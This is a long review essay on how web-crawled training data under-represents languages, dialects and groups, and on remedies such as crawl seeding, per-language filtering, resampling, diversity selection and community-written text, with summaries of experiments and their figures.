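Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. A language with few web pages is often spoken in a poorer country, written in a script that models handle inefficiently, and of little commercial interest to developers. Any of these could lower a model's accuracy. Schwöbel and colleagues say they did not establish by experiment what causes erasure, even though the corpus and model matched very closely.

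To show that the corpus is the cause, researchers have to change it and train a new model while keeping everything else the same. They have done this for accuracy. When Foroutan's team increased English's share of a fixed amount of training text, the models eventually got worse at predicting text in the other languages. The models were small, and the experiments measured prediction rather than usefulness, but the link between the amount of text in a language and how well a model handles that language is about as well established as anything in this field.

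There are fewer such experiments on stereotypes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used small models that take little compute to retrain. For every sentence in the corpus that contained a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender switched (for "she is a nurse", they would add "he is a nurse"), which made the corpus about 59% larger. To check that any change didn't come simply from the extra text, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates.

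Gender bias grew steadily during training on the original corpus. The gender-balanced corpus clearly curbed this growth, whereas the random duplicates reduced bias only slightly. Repeating the balanced training from different random starting points gave similar results. The balanced model learned some features of language more slowly but nearly caught up after longer training.

This is good evidence that the content of a corpus can cause a stereotype. The same test would be harder to run for dialect prejudice or for most minority groups, because software can switch "she" to "he" but can't as easily turn a page of standard English into convincing AAL. *Rewriting History* (2025), which sets out a general recipe for altering training data and retraining, notes that earlier experiments of this kind each used a method that doesn't transfer easily to other questions. Many of them were about how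 models learn facts, such as details from invented biographies.

Searching a model's training data for the source of its output takes fewer resources. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) did this for OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data are public. The model wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures, and the study checked whether each item it named was associated with that culture in the training documents. The model produced more of these memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some rare ones. It also named extremely common foods and clothes whichever culture the prompt mentioned.

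This helps explain how omission happens. When the data contain too few links between a culture and its own dishes, the model defaults to whatever is most common overall. The evidence does not come from a causal test, because nobody added documents about the cultures that rarely appear in the data and retrained the model.

Tracing a bias to its training data works less well when no single document contains the bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) sometimes found one training example that explained a biased answer, but for the large majority of the biased prompts it tested, no example stood out. The paper says the cause is probably spread over many documents. If so, removing the most offensive pages about a group might leave most of the bias in place, because it would also come from thousands of unremarkable pages.

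### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task or for good behaviour. A bias in the finished model could come from either stage.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether stereotypes learned from internet text carry over into models fine-tuned for particular tasks. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may do little for its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. Pretraining still mattered, though, since simply changing how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had no useful effect on a pretrained model.

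An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), found more support for reducing bias early. It found that after a model was fine-tuned to reduce bias on one or more tasks, the benefits could carry over when the model was fine-tuned again on another task without further precautions. The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different tasks and methods of reducing bias. Together they suggest that a less biased pretrained model sometimes helps but is not enough by itself.

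Both studies used older models that performed a single task. Chatbots go through more varied later training, usually including a stage in which they learn which of two answers people prefer. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tested whether this stage could remove dialect prejudice. The base models Llama 3 and Mistral 7B had very different patterns of bias before this stage, and the training left those patterns mostly unchanged. The researchers also translated a standard set of preference examples into synthetic AAL. Training on these changed the model's associations only slightly, but the researchers thought longer training might change them more.

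That result suggests that pretraining is the main source of dialect prejudice, at least in those models. It doesn't establish which feature of pretraining is responsible, because Llama 3 and Mistral differ in their design as well as their data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) shows how one could separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. It varies the fine-tuning data across models with different pretraining, and repeats the training to measure how much bias scores vary by chance. But it studies flaws in reasoning, such as overvaluing certain outcomes, and its method has not yet had a comparable test on prejudice against social groups.

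Preference training can also add its own bias. It often uses a separate reward model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in AAL and often scored standard English higher. A chatbot trained to get high scores from such a reward model would learn to avoid AAL even if its pretraining text had contained plenty of it.

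More targeted training can work well for a narrow problem. Schwöbel and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 directly on their erasure score, which removed most of the erasure but raised perplexity on ordinary text by roughly 5%. The improvement was weaker for phrasings unlike those in its training. Kondapally and colleagues had less success when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. Effect sizes fell for about half the traits and rose for others, including intelligence. A country's probability is a single number that training can raise, whereas prejudice against a dialect affects many different judgements.

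### Splitting words into tokens

Before a model can read a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Common words usually get one token each, but rare ones get several. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, for instance, splits "Uganda" into "U", "g" and "anda". The model's probability for the name is then a product:

$$P(\text{Uganda}) = P(\text{U}) \times P(\text{g} \mid \text{U}) \times P(\text{anda} \mid \text{Ug}).$$

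Names that are split into several tokens tend to get lower probabilities, although the split would make no difference in a perfect model. Schwöbel and colleagues cite research showing that this mostly affects poorer countries. Some of the erasure they measured could therefore come from the tokenizer, but the close match with the Pile suggests it isn't the main cause.

For whole languages, the effect is much bigger. Burkert and colleagues measured how many tokens a text needs per character, relative to English. Google's tokenizer needed 3.4 times as many for Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, and 2.2 times as many for Khmer. The tokenizers from Mistral and NVIDIA needed 10 to 13 times as many for the same languages. Developers charge by the token and limit how many a model can take in at once, so the same Khmer document can cost about six times as much to process with one company's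 model as with another's. (Comparisons with English are rougher, because a character carries more information in some scripts than in others.)

Tokenizers are only partly a separate explanation from the corpus, because developers normally build them from the most frequent sequences in their data, so a language with little text gets few tokens of its own. But the difference between Google's and Mistral's tokenizers shows how much the developer's choices matter. That difference may also partly explain why Gemini 3 Flash was so far ahead on low-resource translation, though Google could equally have had more text in those languages.

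### Groups that no test covers

Missing benchmarks can make a gap worse by hiding it. Developers compare training mixes by their benchmark scores, and a change that ruins a model's Kamtapuri has no effect on a score that doesn't include Kamtapuri. FLORES-200, one of the broadest collections of translated sentences, covers 200 languages, which is less than 3% of the 7,613 living languages that *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) counts.

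Burkert and colleagues deliberately included small languages, but only those with a settled written standard and an institution that maintains it. They had to exclude Kurdish, for example, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. These rules make it easier to judge which answers are right, but they favour languages backed by a government. Minorities without that backing are likely to have less web text and fewer tests.

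A low bias score in a small language also means little unless the model understands the language. *AmchiBias* (2026) measures bias about groups in Goa with pairs of sentences in English and Konkani. In tests of this type, a model counts as biased if it consistently assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its partner. A model that can't read Konkani would choose more or less at random, and so get a low bias score.

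### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training data of their main models. Outsiders can test what these models write and count the tokens they are billed for, but they can't count the training pages in Tigrinya, trace an answer to its source or retrain a model without certain documents. For closed models, a language's share of Common Crawl is therefore only a proxy for its share of the training data.

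Common Crawl seems to be a reasonable stand-in for the training data of closed models, since it predicted average scores well in a test that included many of them. But Burkert and colleagues averaged open and closed models together, so the correlation could be weaker for closed ones. The smaller losses of closed models in *LoWAgent* would fit a weaker correlation. Their developers may have bought or commissioned text in small languages, trained longer on the text they had, or done more work on those languages after pretraining. Any of these would weaken the link between the public web and the finished model, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

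It is also unclear whether the stereotypes about AAL writers found in Claude Haiku come from its pretraining text, its preference training or both, and only Anthropic has the data to find out.

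## Ways to raise the share of under-represented groups

Developers and volunteers have tried to correct the imbalance at nearly every step, from the web addresses a crawler starts with to the weight each example gets in training. Most of these methods change what a model is trained on, but fewer studies have tested whether the model then works better for under-represented groups. The clearest gains so far are in languages that already have a fair amount of text.

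### Seeding the crawl

A site that nobody links to may never enter Common Crawl's database, and the simplest remedy is to add its address directly. Common Crawl (2024) introduced the Web Languages Project to collect addresses of sites from speakers of languages other than English. It adds these to its seed crawl, which looks for new links. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). If the seed crawl is the quick side crawl that starts from 40 million homepages, the contributed addresses are about one in 8,500 of its starting points.

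Speakers are also needed to check the submissions. No native speaker had yet reviewed the lists for 42 languages, including Welsh, Māori and Uyghur. Common Crawl's language detector doesn't recognise a few of these languages, such as Cornish and Sardinian, so the crawl's statistics can't show whether the new addresses help.

In 2025, Data Science for Social Impact, a lab in Pretoria, organised a campaign for African languages in which 85 contributors from 19 countries chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages. The lab credits the campaign with adding 343,000 African-language pages to Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl. Compared with the previous crawl, Setswana pages increased by 279%, Sango pages by 259% and Luganda pages by 160%. The added pages make up only about 0.016% of the crawl's 2.2 billion pages, but would be more than a quarter of its African-language pages.

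Some of this growth might have happened anyway, since the mix of pages can change a lot from one crawl to the next. The lab reports that the crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. The added African-language pages amount to about 1% of that total, so most of what the crawler found on those domains was probably in other languages or mislabeled. The lab's strict checking kept only 109,062 of 892,000 shortlisted pages.

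Seeding mainly improves presence, because it can add sites to the archive that the crawler had never discovered. It raises a language's share a little, and portrayal still depends on what the sites contain. It can't help people who write only in Facebook groups. The campaign's results are page counts, which don't show whether a model trained on the new pages writes better Setswana.

### Filters fitted to each language

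Filters designed for English can discard good text in other languages. A rule that rejects pages with unusually short or long words, for example, will misjudge Chinese, which has short words, and German, which has long ones. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) automatically adapts its filtering to each language and applies it to 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

For some rules, they calculated what fraction of English Wikipedia the English cutoff would remove, then chose a cutoff in each other language that removed the same fraction of its Wikipedia. For others, they removed the most extreme 10% of the reference text. They trained 207 small models to compare several such methods. Wikipedia can be a poor reference because in some languages it contained so much English that the software listed English words among the language's most common.

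Penedo and colleagues also adjusted how confident the language detector had to be for each language, whereas mC4, an older multilingual dataset, had used a cutoff of 0.7 for all of them. Russian and Arabic models did best with cutoffs above 0.8, while Swahili did best at about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. The team set each cutoff one standard deviation below the language's median confidence, within a range of 0.3 to 0.9.

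Small languages needed another check because their collections contained so much text from larger related languages. For each language, the team listed words that are common in it and rare elsewhere. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of these words. The team removed those documents unless the web address suggested that the language was right. A manual check of three languages showed that this filtering improved precision by almost 30% in some cases. The filtering lowers a small language's measured share, but more of the remaining text is in that language.

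To test FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained separate models for 14 languages, including Swahili and Telugu. In 11 of them, models trained on FineWeb2 scored higher than models trained on earlier multilingual datasets, although datasets that specialists had designed for a single language sometimes did better. For speakers of under-represented languages, these are measured gains in models' reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning. The tests didn't cover bias, and none of the 14 languages is very small.

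The dataset includes the smallest languages but has little text in them. It covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Two studies have gone further and built strict quality filters for one language. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) used three classifiers to select coherent, informative and educational pages from FineWeb2's 496 million German documents. About 5% passed all three. A small model trained on this core for 3.6 passes averaged 39.2% on six tests, compared with 34.4% for a model trained once on a random sample as long as those passes combined. The choice of filter mattered a lot, since a model trained for 4.8 passes on another filtered German set averaged 33.1%.

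German has enough text that a filter can discard most of it, but keeping 5% of a language with a million tokens would leave only 50,000, about the length of a short novel. The tests also consisted mostly of questions translated from English, so a model could score well on them even if a filter had removed nearly all the Bavarian text.

Filtering web pages for quality can change the mix of topics in a language's training data. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) used Google's Gemma 3 model to rate over a million Romanian pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to copy its ratings. Further training on the selected pages improved a Llama 2 model's scores on Romanian versions of three standard tests more than training on unfiltered pages did. However, the filtered Romanian text had much less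 science and mathematics than filtered English text. Food and dining made up similar shares of the text in both languages before filtering, but filtering raised the share in Romanian and lowered it in English. A Romanian model trained this way would be trained on more text about food and less about science and mathematics than its English counterpart, partly because of the filter.

### Repeating scarce text

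Developers can also make a model read scarce text more often. A common rule is to sample language $l$ with probability

$$p_l = \frac{n_l^{a}}{\sum_k n_k^{a}},$$

where $n_l$ is the amount of text in the language and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$, every language keeps its natural share. With $a = 0$, all languages have equal shares.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 units of English and 1 unit of Hausa, and each language is weighted by its size raised to the power $a$. If $a = 0.3$, English has a weight of $1000^{0.3}$, or about 7.9, and Hausa has a weight of 1. Hausa's share is then $1/8.9$, or about 11%.

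| $a$ | Hausa's share | Readings of the Hausa text | Readings of the English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 0.50 |

At $a = 0.3$, the model trains on only a ninth less English text, but it trains on the same Hausa pages 112 times. After many repetitions, a model starts to memorise the pages. Its loss on them keeps falling, while its loss on new Hausa text stops falling and may rise. Repetition also multiplies labelling mistakes. If a language detector has labelled a list of English football clubs as Hausa, the model trains on that list 112 times.

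Aynetdinov and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit of repetition began to shrink after four readings. In other experiments, up to ten readings of strictly filtered text worked better than one reading of an unfiltered collection ten times as large. Aynetdinov and colleagues' own German core was still ahead after seven readings. The safe number of readings seems to depend on the quality of the text, and developers often cap it. In the Hausa example, a cap of four readings would limit Hausa to 0.4% of training, and a cap of ten to 1%, even with $a = 0.3$.

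Rolf and colleagues' formula for a group's best share of the data has the same form as this sampling rule, with $a$ equal to about 0.67 when their exponent $p$ is 0.5. But their formula assumes that the extra examples are new, so it probably overstates the benefit of repeating existing ones.

Within each language, FineWeb2 keeps one copy of each page but repeats some pages up to ten times. Penedo and colleagues noticed that pages with a moderate number of near-copies on the web usually passed their filters more often than pages with no copies or a huge number of them, so they repeated the pages from the best-performing range. This generally improved the models, but it may also put a minority within a language at a disadvantage, because other sites are less likely to copy pages from a small community's website.

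Even repeating text many times during training does little for the smallest languages. The Data Science for Social Impact lab combined its crawl pages with FineWeb2 and other open datasets into a collection of 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of it, while 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each. Repeating a million tokens ten times would supply 0.001% of a trillion-token training run. The lab removed exact duplicates, but several of its sources draw on the same web pages, so near-copies may inflate the token count.

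Resampling changes only a group's share of the training data. It cannot add text in a language the corpus lacks, and repeating hostile pages about a group does not improve how the group is portrayed. Resampling can also make the model worse for other users. When Foroutan's team gave rarer languages larger shares in a 400-language model, its loss on English rose slightly.

### Selecting for variety without group labels

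Most photographs and English web pages have no label for the group they come from. Developers can instead reduce the amount of very common material of every kind, in the hope that rare groups benefit along with rare birds and rare machines. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, developed a way to do this for images:

1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images are close together.
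2. K-means sorts the images into millions of small clusters.
3. The software then clusters the centres of those clusters, and repeats this for several levels.
4. It draws images as equally as possible from the top-level clusters, then from the clusters inside each of them, down to single images.

Running k-means only once would preserve much of the imbalance. Vo and colleagues give an example with 5,000 points between 0.9 and 1.1, two points at 2 and two at 3. Sensible clusters would be centred at 1, 2 and 3, but k-means splits the 5,000 points in half and groups the other four together, because this reduces the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres by more than half. In their collection of web images, ordinary k-means used 300 of its 10,000 clusters for pictures of websites.

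Where images have density $p$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, the density of k-means centres is roughly proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$. After $T$ levels it is proportional to

$$p^{\left(\frac{d}{d+2}\right)^T}.$$

In two dimensions, an area 10,000 times as crowded as another has 100 times the density of centres after one level of clustering, 10 times after two and about 3 times after three. Image networks use hundreds of dimensions, where $d/(d+2)$ is close to 1 and the formula predicts that the densities even out much more slowly. The method worked better in practice than the formula predicts, perhaps because real images vary in far fewer ways than the number of dimensions suggests. The researchers also repeated the clustering several times at most levels.

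Vo and colleagues' method never repeats an image. When a cluster has fewer images than its quota, the method keeps them all, so a rare group's share grows only because the method discards other images. Vo and colleagues reduced 743 million images to 100 million, so no group's share could have grown more than 7.4 times.

They then trained the same network on the full collection and on the balanced selection and tested both versions on Dollar Street, a comparison missing from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 curation experiments. They also trained it on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

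| Training images | Low-income homes | High-income homes | Africa | Europe | Species (iNaturalist 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full web collection | 65.4 | 89.8 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 72.2 |
| Balanced selection | 66.7 | 89.7 | 72.7 | 89.0 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-22k | 65.1 | 89.4 | 72.1 | 89.2 | 81.5 |

Balancing the web images improved species recognition by 8.4 points but accuracy on low-income homes by only 1.3. The smaller gain could be due to chance, because the test has 289 homes and only one model was trained on each dataset. A model trained on web images without this balancing was also about as accurate on low-income homes as one trained on a large hand-curated collection, which supports the weaker version of the inclusion claim.

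Vo and colleagues suggest that their web collection may not have been diverse enough to close the gap. Balancing the images by visual concept may also be part of the reason. It may put a kitchen in rural Malawi in the same cluster as thousands of kitchens from richer homes, and random sampling from that cluster wouldn't raise the share of poorer kitchens. The method also cut several large clusters of bedrooms, indoor scenes and buildings from 5% of the images to 0.6%, which would not have helped a model recognise household objects.

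The procedure still depends on human choices, because the network that measured similarity was trained on ImageNet. When the researchers used a network trained on the web collection instead, the selected data gave worse results on several tests than using no selection. With a smaller model, accuracy at identifying species was 65.9% on the full collection, 75.7% with the ImageNet-based selection and 63.0% with the web-based one.

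Later image models have used the method at larger scale. Meta selected most of the training images for *DINOv3* this way. In a shorter training experiment, the clustered selection alone raised species accuracy from 70.1% to 81.3%, though it slightly lowered one of two ImageNet scores. *SigLino* (2025) describes a balanced set of 200 million images, selected from 2.3 billion with a version of the method that needed 12 computing nodes instead of an estimated 45. *SigLino* used DINOv3 to measure similarity, and *DINOv3* used DINOv2. If an early network can't distinguish one group's clothes or houses from another's, later networks trained on images selected with it may have the same problem.

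Vo and colleagues also tried the method on two text collections from Common Crawl, and it improved language models' scores on every English test they used. Those tests measured knowledge and common sense, so the results don't show whether the selection kept more African American Language (AAL).

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, select text by how much each document adds to what they have already chosen. If $z$ is the list of numbers that represents a document, its leverage score is

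$$\ell(z) = \sum_i \frac{\tilde z_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda},$$

where $\tilde z_i$ measures how much of theme $i$ the document contains, $\sigma_i^2$ is how common that theme is in the chosen text, and $\lambda$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are only two themes, one with 99% of the chosen text and the other with 1%. A document entirely about the common theme scores about 1, and one entirely about the rare theme scores about 100. The software repeatedly adds the highest-scoring documents and recalculates.

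This made the selected text more varied than a random sample, with a 21% higher score on a standard measure of diversity. The effect on models was small. When Ma and colleagues kept half of their Common Crawl text, average accuracy on seven English tests was 48.2%, compared with 47.7% for a random half. When they kept 40%, accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 47.7% for a random 40%.

The DCLM quality filter removed so much code-related text from Common Crawl that models trained on the rest did worse at code. This finding is relevant to minority groups because the same filter produced DCLM-Baseline, which has one of the lowest shares of African American Language (AAL) of any corpus that Deas and colleagues examined. Selecting text by leverage score might keep more AAL, but this method also favors other unusual text, including garbled pages and text with the wrong language label. Testing it would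 mean measuring each dialect's share of the selected text, then testing models trained on that text on those dialects.

Both selection methods can raise the share of whatever the software classifies as different, but they can't add a group that is absent from the collection. They may make the portrayal of groups already in the collection more varied by removing some near-identical pages, though the results on English tests and species don't measure that.

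### Balancing known groups

When examples do have group labels, developers can change how much each group counts in training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which a small group barely affects. Equal sampling gives every group the same weight. Worst-group training minimises

$$\max_g L_g,$$

the loss of whichever group the model currently serves worst.

Suppose a group with 0.1% of the data has a loss of 5 and everyone else has a loss of 3. Reducing the group's loss to 3 lowers the ordinary average by only 0.002. It lowers the average by 1 if the two groups are sampled equally, and it lowers the maximum group loss, which worst-group training minimizes, by 2. However, a group may have a high loss because its examples are full of errors, and worst-group training then gives those errors more weight.

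Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested both approaches on the safety filters that image generators use to block requests that seem harmful. They used a language model to translate 4,616 requests from standard American English into five other varieties. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American Language and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos hardly changed the rate, so the increases came from the dialects and not from unfamiliar spelling in general.

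They then trained new filters with the same design, changing the amount of dialect in the training data but not the total amount of data. The groups were the six varieties of English, each split into harmful and harmless requests. The last column is the average difference in false alarms between standard English and the other varieties.

| Standard English in the data | Training method | Accuracy on the worst group | False-alarm gap (points) |
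|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.5% | Equal sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 |
| 99.5% | Equal sampling and worst-group loss | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from equal sampling and that the worst-group loss adds little. The worst-group loss does seem to add little, but it is less certain that equal sampling accounts for most of the improvement. Accuracy at 99.5% had standard deviations of 17 to 20 points across the ten training runs, so an advantage of 6 points could easily be chance.

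Adding a little real variety to the data has a much clearer effect. Going from no dialect to 1%, which would be only about 40 requests given the dataset's size, almost eliminated the gap with ordinary training. Here, including some dialect seems to have mattered more than how much was included, though the task was unusually easy. A language model wrote all the dialect, probably more uniformly than real speakers would. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the filters could have learned to tell the collections apart.

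This measurement directly shows better treatment of dialect, but it comes from a small supervised classifier. Applying the method to pretraining would require group labels for billions of pages, and automatic dialect labels are so often wrong that developers would also give more weight to lists of search terms mislabeled as dialect. Neither equal sampling nor worst-group training changes how the examples portray people.

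### Text collected by communities

When a language has hardly any text online, people have to write, record or digitise more. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, organises speakers to create translations and labelled text. About 80 volunteers did similar work across many more regions to build CommonLID.

The cost of paying writers makes it hard to build a pretraining corpus from newly written text. At 500 words an hour and $10 an hour, a million words would take one writer about a year of full-time work and cost $20,000. A billion words would take a thousand writers a year and cost $20 million, and general-purpose models train on trillions of tokens. Scanning old newspapers or schoolbooks is cheaper where they exist, though somebody still has to correct the scanned text.

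A few thousand good sentences in an under-represented language can be more useful as test questions, fine-tuning examples or training data for a language detector than as pretraining text. For example, a detector trained mostly on scripture could find more of the language in every crawl if volunteers added some ordinary conversation to its training data, without further work from the volunteers.

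Collecting text from community members can add a group to the training data when the web has no text from it, and it lets contributors choose how the text portrays them. It barely changes the group's share unless developers repeat the text during training. Contributors may also be better educated and better connected than other speakers, and they may disagree with developers about consent and control over the text. To measure the benefit for the wider community, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the new text and one without, and ask speakers to judge the output of each.

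## The case for and against curating web data at scale

Better seeding, fitted filters and community collections are all forms of curation, and some people oppose any curation of web data. Supporters argue that an uncurated crawl leaves many people out, contains a lot of abuse and produces weaker models. Opponents argue that filters make mistakes, that somebody has to decide what counts as good writing, and that a model may need to see hateful text to recognise it. Experiments support parts of both cases.

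### Why size doesn't bring diversity

The best-known argument for curation, made by Bender and colleagues in 2021, is that web data leaves some people out at several stages, so a larger crawl repeats the same imbalance. Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Harassment drives some people off the big platforms and onto smaller sites that crawlers are less likely to reach, and word filters then remove part of what they write there.

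"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Bender et al., 2021) warns that a fixed dataset preserves the language of its time. When a social movement changes how people talk about a group, a model trained on older pages keeps the older portrayal. The paper recommends budgeting for curation and documentation from the start, and collecting only as much data as the developers can document.

The argument about diversity is right about each group's share of the data, but it is less convincing about usefulness, because Dollar Street results were better with 100 billion image pairs.

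### Abuse in the raw crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, measured how much hate speech and sexual content Common Crawl contains. They took a random 1% of the files in a crawl from late 2020 and filtered the pages by language, which left 5.8 million. To find hate speech, they used a list of abusive terms, a fairly simple classifier called HateSonar and a neural network called DELIMIT. They also sorted the pages into thirds by perplexity to test whether a common quality filter would remove the abuse.

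| Pages flagged for | All pages | Third with lowest perplexity | Third with highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (three or more listed terms) | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Hate speech (DELIMIT) | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| Hate speech (HateSonar) | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Sexual content (three or more listed terms) | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |

Keeping only low-perplexity pages would remove most of the pornography but little of the hate speech, presumably because a racist essay can be as fluent as an encyclopaedia article.

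The three rates for hate speech are similar, but the detectors often flagged different pages. HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy, while many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages but didn't report how many were hateful. The true rate could be well below 4%, or above 6% if each detector missed what the others found.

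A low overall rate of hateful pages can also hide a very high rate among pages about one group. If 4% of all pages were hateful, a tenth of those attacked one small minority, and 1% of all pages mentioned that minority, then pages attacking it would make up 40% of the pages that mention it. This is the best fairness argument for removing abuse, because collecting more pages from the same web would leave that share unchanged.

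### Lessons from archives

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, suggest that AI developers learn from archivists, who have collected records of human life for much longer. An archive starts with a mission statement that names the topics or groups it is meant to cover. Full-time curators weigh the benefits and risks of each addition and keep a record of what they accept and reject. AI researchers more often start with whatever data is easy to get. Judging by titles, at least 12 papers at a 2019 computational linguistics conference dealt with Twitter or other social media, and nine more with online news.

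Developers who start from a mission can more easily notice what their data leaves out. Jo and Gebru mention the United Arab Emirates, where social stigma discourages women from photographing their faces. A developer who collects whatever faces are online will get few photographs of these women and may never ask why.

Curating web data at scale doesn't require people to read every page, which would take about 18,000 people a year for the 2.2 billion pages of the latest crawl, at one minute per page. One person could instead spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 websites in about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work. That would cover most of the known sites in many small languages, and volunteers for Common Crawl's Web Languages Project already do something similar.

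Careful curation can also exclude people, as the history of archives shows. According to Jo and Gebru, the earliest archives served governments, and archivists began to record the lives of ordinary people in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. Even an archive with trained staff and a clear mission can leave out most of the population if its mission doesn't include them. One response is the community archive, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes as a collection built and in effect owned by the people it represents.

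### What quality filtering improves

Most developers filter web data because their models then score higher on standard tests. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some models, they removed the pages that scored worst on a quality classifier Google had used for its PaLM model. Removing the worst 9% of C4 raised average performance on question-answering tests by 2.5%. Removing 54% still left the average 0.7% above the unfiltered model's, but performance on questions about books fell by 6.7%.

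Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, investigated why such filters work. Developers train the classifier on equal numbers of pages from the crawl and from a reference set of good text. A perfect classifier would give page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{crawl}}(x)$ are the probabilities of finding such a page in each collection. A page can therefore score highly because it is very unlike the crawl, even if it isn't typical of the reference set. As Nait Saada and colleagues made the filter stricter, test scores generally rose, but the models often became worse at predicting the reference text. They conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that developers are wrong to think of it as a way of imitating good ones.

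One of their experiments supports this conclusion less than they suggest. A model trained on a large "high-quality" set scored 50.1%, while a model trained on pages that a filter selected using that set as its reference scored 53.8%. But the high-quality set was itself the top fifth of a crawl, as ranked by an earlier filter, and the new filter kept only the top 1% of pages. The experiment mostly shows that a strict filter beat a mild one, and a filter that discards 99% of pages also removes a lot that isn't noise.

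The formula also helps explain why pages from small groups can score low. Rarity in the crawl doesn't lower their scores unless the group is even rarer in the reference set. If a dialect makes up 0.2% of the crawl and 0.01% of the reference set, a typical page in it scores about 0.05. If developers raised its share of the reference set to 0.2%, that score would rise to about 0.5. Changing a fairly small reference set could therefore change the treatment of millions of pages. Nobody seems to have tested this on a dialect, and real pages also differ in topic and length.

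### Whose idea of quality

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's scores measure general quality. They reasoned that a model trained on a better collection should predict even the worse text more accurately than a model trained on the worse text. This mostly held when they made the worse text by randomly shuffling the words of some documents, but not when the classifier ranked the text. They concluded that the classifier makes the training data more like the tests developers use.

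One objection to curation is that "quality" depends on whoever defines it. For example, a filter tuned to school science questions can remove nearly all the African American Language (AAL) in a corpus without lowering the score on those questions, because they contain no AAL. The same problem affects specialised writing. Longpre and colleagues found that biomedical papers and computer code scored low on the PaLM classifier, although few people would call them bad text.

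Stricter filtering doesn't always raise test scores. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reports that filtering Common Crawl too aggressively made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. It suggests that the classifier's score is only a rough substitute for what developers want, so filtering too hard by that score does harm. The models in Nait Saada's study did better with strict filters partly because there was always enough text left to train on without repetition, which is rarely the case for small languages.

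### Judging content at the point of use

Common Crawl's director defends leaving the archive as it is. In Baack's 2023 interviews, the director said that anyone who wants to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion", and objected to the idea that a person may read a web page but a machine may not. Some researchers need hateful pages, so removing them from a shared archive would impose one user's decision on everyone.

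The known errors of automatic filters strengthen the case against filtering Common Crawl itself. Researchers could measure how unevenly Google's blocklist treated African American Language because the removed pages were still in Common Crawl. If Common Crawl had applied the blocklist, every later dataset built from it would have had the same gap, and nobody could have checked what was missing.

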